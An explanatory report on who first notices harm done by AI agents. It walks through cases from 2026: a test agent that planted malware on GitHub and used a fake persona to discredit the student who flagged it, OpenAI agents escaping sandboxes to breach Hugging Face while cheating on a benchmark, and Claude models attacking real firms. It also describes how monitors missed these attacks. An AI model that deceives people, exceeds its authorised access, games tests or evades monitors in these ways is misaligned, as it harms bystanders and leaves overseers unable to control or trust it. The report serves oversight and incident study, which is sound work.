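# Who Notices First When AI Agents Cause Harm: Outside Parties as a Detection Channel

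## What does it mean for an outside party to detect harm done by an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Those tools can reach other people's computers and accounts, so someone other than the agent's maker or user may be the first to notice harm it does. How long the harm continues depends largely on how soon somebody notices it and whether that person can contact whoever runs the agent.

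In late July 2026, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for open-source projects to help with, found malware hidden in a proposed change to a small network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. He posted a warning. Two other users insisted he was wrong, but the program's author sided with Demir and rejected the change. Demir thought he had been arguing with a human hacker until Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, told him it was an AI agent from one of its own tests, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026).

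### Who is who

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. In Demir's case that was Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5 powered the agent. The operator is whoever runs the agent at the time, which may be a company, a private user, a testing body such as AISI, or the developer itself. An affected party is a person or organisation whose systems, data, money or reputation the agent harmed or put at risk. The program's author was one, and Demir, who started as a bystander, arguably became another once the agent set out to discredit him in public. An outside party is anyone other than the developer and the operator, including affected parties, bystanders, researchers, platforms and journalists.

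The EU's AI Act uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", and doesn't count a private user as a deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed about their risks, follows the Act in this. In this report, a private user whose agent damages someone else's files is still the agent's operator.

These roles are sometimes wrong in public records. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents. The entry on Demir's case, OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that names the British lab as the AI's developer. Anyone using that entry to count cases would conclude that the same organisation developed and operated the AI.

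An "incident", broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, while a flaw is a weakness that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how the big databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm". The OECD reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The choice of definition probably affects any count of who noticed first, since an attack often stays a near miss because someone alert was watching.

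### Four events on different days

Detection means noticing that something harmful is happening or has happened. Attribution means working out that an AI agent did it, and whose agent it was. Notification means telling another party or an authority. Public disclosure means making the incident known to everyone.

Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent that orders stock. The agent finds a supplier's password on a public web page, logs in, and delays other customers' orders so that the wholesaler's arrives sooner.

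| Date | What happens | Kind of event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2 | The agent alters the supplier's delivery schedule | First harmful act |
| March 5 | A clerk at the supplier finds the altered schedule | Detection by the affected party |
| March 9 | A security contractor concludes from the pattern of logins that an AI agent did it, but cannot tell whose | Partial attribution |
| March 12 | The supplier complains to the hosting company behind the connection, which forwards the complaint to the wholesaler | Notification of the operator |
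| March 13 | The wholesaler finds the logins in its agent's records | Full attribution |
| March 20 | The wholesaler tells the model's developer | Notification of the developer |
| April 10 | A trade newspaper runs the story | Public disclosure |

The detection lag is the time from the first harmful act to the first detection by a named party, so it depends on which party is named. The supplier's lag was three days. The wholesaler found out after ten days and the developer after eighteen, in both cases only because somebody told them.

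Public disclosure can also come before attribution. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a format for incident reports in 2025 with separate fields for the time an incident occurred, "if known", and the time it was detected. AI incident databases record dates less strictly. *Whose Risks Count?* used the date when the harm began if a record gave one, and otherwise the date under which the database listed the case. The OECD's entry on Demir carries the date of the Reuters story, August 20, more than three weeks after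 the events.

### How an incident comes to light

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes detection as identifying and analysing signals that an incident may have occurred. These signals can arrive by at least six routes.

- The operator's own monitoring raises an alarm. On July 28 AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The alarm came from general security monitoring; AISI had built nothing to watch the agents as they worked.
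- Somebody goes through the logs later. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of old cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts. Staff came across these in August, while preparing material for the independent evaluator METR, and found a fourth case in them that dated from January.
- The affected party notices trouble on its own systems. At Hugging Face, software that sifts security data for anomalies connected several warning signs.
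- A bystander or researcher stumbles on the harm, as Demir did.
- A platform's automatic defences block the agent or lock its account. GitHub suspended one account that an agent had used in AISI's tests, and the agent then appealed against the suspension, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts. A platform can do this without anyone asking what sort of user was behind the account, so a block may be detection with no attribution at all.
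- The press finds the story. In Demir's case reporters came late: Reuters added names and details sixteen days after AISI had published a redacted account.

Security specialists have long used codes to record how an incident was discovered. STIX's *DiscoveryMethodVocab 2.0*, part of a standard language for exchanging information about cyberattacks, has separate codes for a log review, a report from an affected customer or partner, a report from an unrelated party, and a discovery made while investigating something else. None of them covers discovery by the press or by a platform that locks an account.

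One incident can involve several routes to detection. AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), attributes the failure of the Mythos 5 agents to human vigilance, platform defences and agents using up their allowance of tokens (units of text). Automatic monitors also miss some problems within a provider's own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. This figure doesn't measure outside detection, because employees count as human reporters too. But the same paper argues that developers and operators may have no means of detecting some incidents, especially those whose effects are spread thinly over many people. Detecting these incidents depends on the people affected reporting them.

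### Why agents are a harder case than chatbots

A chatbot's mistakes mostly affect the person using it, though they can also harm someone else, such as when the chatbot tells the user something false about another person. The user has an account with the company, a copy of the conversation and usually a button for complaints.

An agent acts on systems whose owners may never have heard of its operator. These owners have no contract with the operator and cannot see its logs, so they have only what reaches them, such as a login, an email, or a code change from an unfamiliar username. Demir saw what looked like two strangers agreeing with each other, while AISI could read the agent's reasoning. An excerpt reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows that the agent planned to post the second account's endorsement a few minutes after its own reply so that the endorsement would look independent.

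In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) focus their proposal for investigating incidents on this gap. They point out that public reports usually lack the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its browsing history, and that without these records it is hard to establish why an agent did what it did. They want developers and deployers to keep the records and give them to investigators on request.

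The operator can also miss the harm. In the invented example above, the wholesaler's log would show a successful login and an early delivery, neither of which would necessarily look harmful. The customers whose orders were delayed could see the harm, but they had no reason to suspect an AI agent.

### Outside of what?

A company gives a coding agent access to its production database, and the agent deletes the database. The company is both the operator and the affected party, so under the definition given earlier, no outside party has detected the harm. To the agent's developer, however, the company is an outside party. The developer's own monitoring may have detected nothing, in which case it learns of the deletion only if the company complains. Private users can be in the same position. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made the computer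 unusable by changing the system.

The definition of "outside" can greatly change the share of incidents counted as detected by outside parties. In a hypothetical set of ten incidents, the developer's monitoring catches two, operators find damage to their own files in five, and strangers complain in the other three. Outside parties detected 30% of the incidents if "outside" means outside both the developer and the operator, and 80% if it means outside the developer only.

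Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The lower one bears on whether victims and bystanders catch what the people running agents miss. The higher one measures how much a developer would never learn from its own monitoring. The FSB format avoids this ambiguity because the reporting entity states how it discovered the incident, so "external" always means external to that entity. A database compiled from news stories has no reporting entity, so a count based on one has to state whose viewpoint it takes. Here, "external" means outside both the developer and the operator unless a count is labeled as taken from the developer's side.

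### What incidents from testing can show

Many of the best-documented cases, including Demir's, happened during tests of how well AI models can hack. They are relevant because the agents reached real systems and real people. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic's models got online because of a misconfiguration, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. OpenAI's agents exploited a software vulnerability to escape an environment meant to contain them.

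These conditions differ from ordinary use in ways that affect how often such incidents happen. The testers had switched off safeguards against hacking and had assigned the agents to hack something. Some assignments may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that those tasks were the subject of most of the messages agents sent one another about getting around obstacles. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI ran the models with the software and instructions that its coding customers get, and found that the tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. Both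 companies were checking their own products after the fact, but their findings suggest that such behaviour is rarer in ordinary use.

Testing and deployment are not entirely separate, though. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the filters built into Fable 5. Agents' belief that they were in a simulation also doesn't explain everything. Citing follow-up analyses by AISI and Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Mythos 5 continued its attack on the GitHub project even after it was told that its targets were real.

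The tests are weak evidence of how often deployed agents harm strangers, and AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. They are also an uncertain guide to how well operators notice harm. A testing lab keeps full transcripts and has a security team, while a small business running an agent may have neither. But neither AISI nor OpenAI watched its test runs as closely as it now thinks it should have. The evidence applies best to what outsiders can see. If a private customer had been running the agent, Demir would have had the same code and the same two accounts to examine, though he might never have received the message telling him what it was.

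## Who noticed first when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its security team cut off the intruders on July 13, 2026, a week before OpenAI worked out that they were its own agents. But some people at OpenAI had known since late May that agents were getting onto the internet when they shouldn't. In June, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert about related behaviour and let the test continue.

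OpenAI was both the agents' developer and their operator. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, is from METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group.

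### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

Most of what is known about OpenAI's side comes from the technical report it published on August 26. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. The agents could still fetch software packages from a shared internal server running a program called Artifactory. In May some of them started leaving notes for each other on that server, and on May 26 some used it to reach the internet. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the server as a message board, and also saw cases of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told.

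Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated research run wrote files to Hugging Face's site, using Hugging Face users' access tokens that the agents had found exposed online. This is the earliest case OpenAI has confirmed of its agents writing to an outside platform, and OpenAI has no evidence linking it to the July break-in. Hugging Face's July disclosure doesn't mention the incident, so Hugging Face may not have noticed it.

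On June 27 a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for open network connections, inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By this report's definitions, the operator had detected the behaviour and attributed it correctly two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face.

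Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline. The next day responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server, and reported a vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

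The clean-up dealt with a compromised server but didn't address the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating, even though responders had found such a board on June 27. That information didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, says that they should have. The post adds that OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

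That may well be right, though OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident and improving its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the June 27 alert did reach responders. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive.

### Why the timelines start on different days

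OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face's timeline runs from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary, which explains most of the difference. Hugging Face counted the whole campaign, including an early stage on other people's systems. In that stage, the agents took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had made available online. They then used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face.

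According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Dubach notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. This fits OpenAI's dates. The companies differ by several hours on when agents first ran commands with full control of the Modal customer's sandbox. Dubach reports that Hugging Face puts this at 04:01 on July 9, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed case at 11:34.

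So the Modal customer suffered harm two days before Hugging Face did. Hugging Face may also have been the first to notice that harm, since it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while it was still trying to stop the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that on July 28 Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the hack of the customer's assets. The same day, OpenAI said that its agents had got into four accounts on four outside services during the incident and that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", which suggests that at least some of the owners heard about it from OpenAI. Hugging Face, which had a security team and automated detection, noticed quickly, but other affected parties may not have noticed at all.

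### How Hugging Face noticed

The software that connected the warning signs at Hugging Face used a large language model to separate them from everyday noise. This was difficult because the agents had tried so many things. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's collection of excerpts from the company's own timeline, describes about 17,600 actions, with the few that worked hidden among thousands of failures.

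The exact time of detection is unclear. In its disclosure of Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face wrote only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. It also announced that a serious signal would now page a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". This could mean that an earlier signal sat unattended over the weekend, but that is a guess.

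The attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face cut it off. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time around the start of July 12, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. They could not establish why the runs ended. The remaining agents still downloaded some of the company's private source code early on July 13.

Hugging Face then had to work out what thousands of automated actions had done to its systems. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, and they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run on their own machines. With its help, the company did in hours what it says would normally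 take days, and it kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

The METR and Redwood investigators ran into similar filters while analysing the agents' transcripts at OpenAI, until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters. Hugging Face had no such arrangement when it needed one, and OpenAI added it to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models only after the two companies had connected the incidents. A victim without the hardware or staff to run a large open-weight model would have been worse off. The filters hindered the investigation but had no known effect on how quickly Hugging Face noticed the attack.

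Even with detailed logs, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents they were. In its disclosure, it suggested that they ran on either a commercially hosted model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The main model was neither. Hugging Face still reported the break-in to law enforcement and published what it knew.

### How the two companies made the connection

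On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still active in its own research network.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving internal Artifactory accounts. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI writes that this activity was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from a company store of passwords and keys, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

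OpenAI then connected the two incidents in several steps:

1. Its staff traced some of the agents' activity to an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents had been keeping data and attack code there.
2. On July 20 they found credentials for Hugging Face among the files preserved from that account.
3. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate the credentials, which means replacing them so that the old ones stop working.
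4. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to its own break-in.
5. Hugging Face also reported that the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had turned up in its investigation.

At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI confirmed that it had made the connection only through this exchange about credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Two matching credentials suggest a link but don't prove it, because unrelated attackers can steal the same ones. The hostname and the shared storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence. Hugging Face may have had that hostname in its evidence for days without being able to identify it.

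If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI's alert would presumably still have gone off on July 19. OpenAI's staff could still have found the credentials, and Hugging Face would have heard about the break-in nine days after it began. But this depended on the agents attacking their own operator. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after July 13, probably only Hugging Face's public post would have alerted the company.

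This was an internal test, but a deployed agent that harmed only strangers would not set off an alarm of this kind either.

The table gives the main intervals, calculated from the two companies' published dates and times. The start time used for the break-in is 04:38 UTC on July 11, when the agents first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face machine.

| From | To | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- |
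| OpenAI team sees disallowed internet access, about May 26 | Break-in begins, July 11 | About six and a half weeks |
| OpenAI gets the port-sweep alert, June 27 | Break-in begins, July 11 | 14 days |
| Break-in begins, July 11 | Hugging Face has detected it, by July 13 | Under 2 days 10 hours |
| Break-in begins, July 11 | OpenAI gets an alert about its own systems, July 19 | 8 days 7 hours |
| Break-in begins, July 11 | OpenAI makes the connection, July 20 | 9 days |
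| Agents first run code in the Modal customer's sandbox, July 9 | OpenAI makes the connection, July 20 | 11 days |
| Hugging Face publishes its disclosure, July 16 | OpenAI makes the connection, July 20 | 4 days |

Hugging Face's detection lag is an upper limit, based on the last action the agents took in its systems. OpenAI's lag for the harm to Hugging Face is nine days because the July 19 alert contained no information about Hugging Face. OpenAI was also slow to notice the harm to itself, as agents had forged administrator credentials for Artifactory on July 13, six days before the alert.

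### The dispute over who noticed first

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, which prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure. But OpenAI also wrote, directly after describing how a model had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally". Many readers would have taken this to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

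Reuters published a different account in late July. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. Two of them said OpenAI realised some time after Hugging Face's post of July 16. According to the passages skybrian reproduced in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI's staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of July 18–19, and Reuters could not establish what had made them look. OpenAI told Reuters that its reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't respond when asked what they were, as Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* also noted.

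OpenAI's August report confirms the order of events in the Reuters story and adds that the July 19 alert prompted the search through the logs. The sentence in the July statement is therefore true only in a narrow sense, because the attack that OpenAI's security team discovered internally was the one on OpenAI itself.

Some retellings of the Reuters story overstated the role of Hugging Face's blog post. Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, wrote that OpenAI's staff were reading the blog to learn what their own model had done. OpenAI later said that the staff who received the alert saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face until the following day. Having read the post may have helped them recognise the link sooner, but nobody has shown that the post prompted the search.

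Paganini also relays that the two companies did not speak about the break-in until around July 20. This account omits OpenAI's enquiry as a customer on July 17. It is not known whether this was one of the inaccuracies OpenAI had in mind.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in appearing to have caught its own agents. According to Nolan (2026), it had also kept quiet about its agents' earlier hijacking of a German wiki and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. On who noticed first, the August report is more credible than the July statement because OpenAI admits in it to missed warnings and a late discovery.

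### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and three of their researchers spent six days at its offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

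OpenAI set the period the researchers examined, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. That excluded the internal team's sighting in May and everything after July 13, including the alert on July 19 and the matching of evidence the next day. The agreed list of seven questions covered which models were involved, what instructions they had, and how the agents reasoned, collaborated and concealed their actions, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation worked. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

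The researchers also could not run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers warn that these agents made mistakes, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the agents. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

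They could therefore confirm very little about who noticed first. Their transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on July 13. To know what OpenAI's staff saw and when, the public depends on OpenAI's account and on the unnamed people who spoke to Reuters.

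## When did neither the developer nor the victim notice in time?

Neither the developer nor the victim noticed in time in at least two, and possibly all four, of the break-ins that Anthropic found in its old cybersecurity tests. Claude models got into the systems of four outside organisations in the first half of 2026. Anthropic learned of this only when it checked in late July, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. In AISI's tests that month, a bystander gave a public warning, but the operator found out through its own alarm. Meta has confirmed a similar incident but has not said who noticed it.

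All of these were cybersecurity tests, so they are better evidence of who notices a break-in than of how often deployed agents commit one.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic began its search on Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On Monday it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

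Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity. Later in the same post, Anthropic writes that "the affected organisations" had not detected it, although it was still trying to reach the third.

The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of one test included attacks on the same company. The earliest incident dates from April, at least 12 weeks before the search. Another, involving an unreleased research model, apparently took place in June, since June appears as the current month in the model's written reasoning.

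The fourth incident was older still. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's machine in January, but Anthropic found out only in August, at least six months later, from transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, in which the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and Claude then checked the 9.2 million flagged ones more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic has now notified all the affected parties but does not say whether the last two had noticed anything.

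Anthropic already had some of the evidence in its files, in plain English, but nobody there had read it. In all four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. The research model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped its attack. In the January run, the model also tried eight times to give up on the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. A person watching that run would have had good reason to look closer.

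Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, as would a more thorough review of transcripts by either company. It has since tested its monitors on the first three incidents. The new monitors, which can block an agent as it works, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of the actions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case. This was because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%.

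In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor would have flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had written that it had hit a real company. The monitor found nothing suspicious in the commands and their results. Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that the agent had harmed anyone. If so, an operator with complete logs may still need the victim to report the harm.

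METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees, for an initial eight weeks that the two can extend. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. Until it does, nearly everything known about these cases comes from Anthropic, which has not named the victims and has already corrected some details. For example, Anthropic first wrote in September that the research model had got into several systems, and then that it had tried to get into several but got into only one.

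### What the victims could have seen

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked happened to share a name with a fictional company in the test. It ran a web application with 433 users. In the most aggressive of the four runs, the agent downloaded all the users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account. It also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. (CTF stands for "capture the flag", the kind of hacking exercise the agent was doing.) These traces were visible, but a user whose account disappears will probably assume there's a bug, and a strange name is easy to overlook among hundreds of others.

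The agent stopped when the company's server no longer responded. Somebody at the company may have shut the server down, or the agent may have broken it. Anthropic doesn't say which, and it doesn't identify this company as one of the two that had noticed nothing.

The research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found one it could get into. It used a page meant for programmers that exposed passwords, along with SQL injection, an old technique for sending unauthorized commands to a database through a web form. In January, Opus 4.6 found a password in a file on somebody else's machine, used it to gain administrator access, changed settings to make the machine easier to get into, and read one person's personal information.

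None of this took advanced hacking. Anthropic describes weak passwords and services that required no password. An intruder who logs in with a valid password looks much like any other user. The agents also got into the systems that were easiest to break into, and an organisation that leaves passwords exposed probably isn't watching its logs closely either. Hugging Face, by contrast, had a security team and anomaly-detection software, and the agents' thousands of failed attempts there gave the software many signals to detect.

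### What happened when a platform stepped in

In one of Anthropic's incidents, an outside party's defences reacted almost at once. Mythos 5 was trying to break into a fictional company and had found a document telling staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. No package with that name existed. The agent opened an email account with a free, disposable service, used it to register with PyPI, and uploaded a malicious package under that name.

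PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically in less than an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its own credentials in the process, and the agent used them to get into the vendor's live database.

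In Anthropic's four incidents, PyPI is the only party known to have caught anything as it happened. It caught a bad package but had no obvious way to tell that an AI agent had uploaded it, and the contact address it held was for a mailbox the agent had opened. PyPI learned about the agent from Anthropic after the July review.

Removing the package protected anyone who might have downloaded it later, but not the vendor, whose credentials the agent already had. It also didn't stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor was one of the two organisations that had noticed nothing. If it was, a company whose business is catching malicious packages missed a theft carried out through one.

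GitHub's suspension of an account during AISI's tests had similar limits. By then, an agent had created several malicious code repositories that AISI didn't yet know about. Agents in other runs could still pick up accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them. As far as the public record shows, the suspension didn't alert AISI, which later contacted GitHub itself.

Platforms can quickly limit harm without finding out who caused it. But an operator that relies on platforms to alert it may wait a long time, because a platform that blocks an anonymous account doesn't know whom to contact.

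### How a student's warning compared with AISI's own alarm

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which ended up arguing with Sinan Can Demir on GitHub.

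The agent had picked its target by mistake. According to SC Media, it found that a developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in records inside the test network, and concluded that breaking into the developer's projects would help it solve the test. Neither the developer nor Demir had any connection with the test or any reason to expect an attack.

Using the name miraholt31, the agent offered a genuine-looking bug fix for the developer's network scanner, myNetwork, with malware hidden in it. It tried three versions of the malware. Some of the malware was designed not to run during the automatic checks that software projects often use on new contributions, according to *UK Cyber Test*, a summary of AISI's report by the security company Socket. A project that relied on those checks could easily have accepted the change.

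Demir came across it because he wanted to improve his coding portfolio after more than 20 companies had turned him down for internships. He also found a second trap in another of the developer's projects, where a bug report contained hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant. He tested the suspicious code inside a container, a sealed-off environment on his own computer. The agent briefly gained control of the container but could not get out and found no credentials there.

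#### How the fake accounts made him doubt himself

After Demir posted his warning, miraholt31 replied that the code was harmless. The agent altered the code to remove the evidence, kept pressing the developer to accept it, and at one point claimed that the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing. Then a second account joined in under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. "Brandt" wrote that she used myNetwork, had reviewed the change and would find it helpful.

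Two apparent strangers had now given Demir detailed technical reasons why he was wrong. He told Reuters, in the story carried by Carrier Management, that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". But he had run the code and could check what it did, and Anthropic's Claude chatbot confirmed his suspicions when he asked it. So he stood by the warning, and the developer rejected the change.

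A person with less time or less confidence might have apologised and left. The developer would then have seen a withdrawn accusation and an endorsement from a satisfied user. The agent was also sending the developer and a colleague emails from invented people, some with malicious downloads. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

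In this case, the agent fought back against someone who had already noticed and made him doubt his own conclusions, which ordinary malware doesn't do. Most discussions of outside detection assume instead that noticing is the hard part.

#### Who was first, and whether the warning could have reached AISI

Demir was probably the first to notice, though AISI has not published the exact time of his warning. The timeline in its technical report, which Willison reproduces, covers 34.5 hours and includes both the malicious code change and the public warning, so Demir spotted the change less than 34.5 hours after the agent submitted it.

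AISI's alarm about Tor traffic went off on the morning of July 28, and all runs had stopped within an hour. Since the agent was still running when it argued with Demir, his warning must have come before the alarm or less than an hour after it. Between the warning and the shutdown, the agent rewrote its code, replied, brought in the second account and waited a few minutes so that the endorsement would look independent. An AI agent could do all that within an hour, but with little time to spare.

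Demir's warning may have led to the alarm. AISI writes that the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub and that this set off the alarm. SC Media adds that Tor and similar services helped agents in the tests create fake GitHub accounts. If the agent created the Brandt account in response to Demir's warning, it may have used Tor to do so and set off the alarm that way. This is only a guess, because the account may have existed before the warning.

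Whichever came first, Demir could hardly have contacted AISI. He believed he was dealing with a human hacker, and the accounts used invented names and didn't mention a British government lab. GitHub could have checked where the connections came from, but any sent through Tor would have led only to a Tor machine. Demir addressed his warning to the developer, who was the right person to stop the attack but knew no more than he did about who was behind it.

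In one sense, though, the warning did reach AISI. The agent read and answered it, so the text must have passed through the run AISI was hosting, but nobody there was following the run as it happened. A monitor that looked for outsiders objecting to an agent's actions could have caught a public accusation of malware, and Demir wouldn't have needed to know whom to call.

AISI correctly writes that it identified the behaviour through its own procedures, and nothing suggests that its security team had heard of Demir before the alarm. It found the behaviour about three days after the first unsanctioned action. It then told GitHub, the developer and Demir, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it had been testing.

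AISI then checked past transcripts for older cases it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time iTnews reported on the incident. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### What Meta has confirmed

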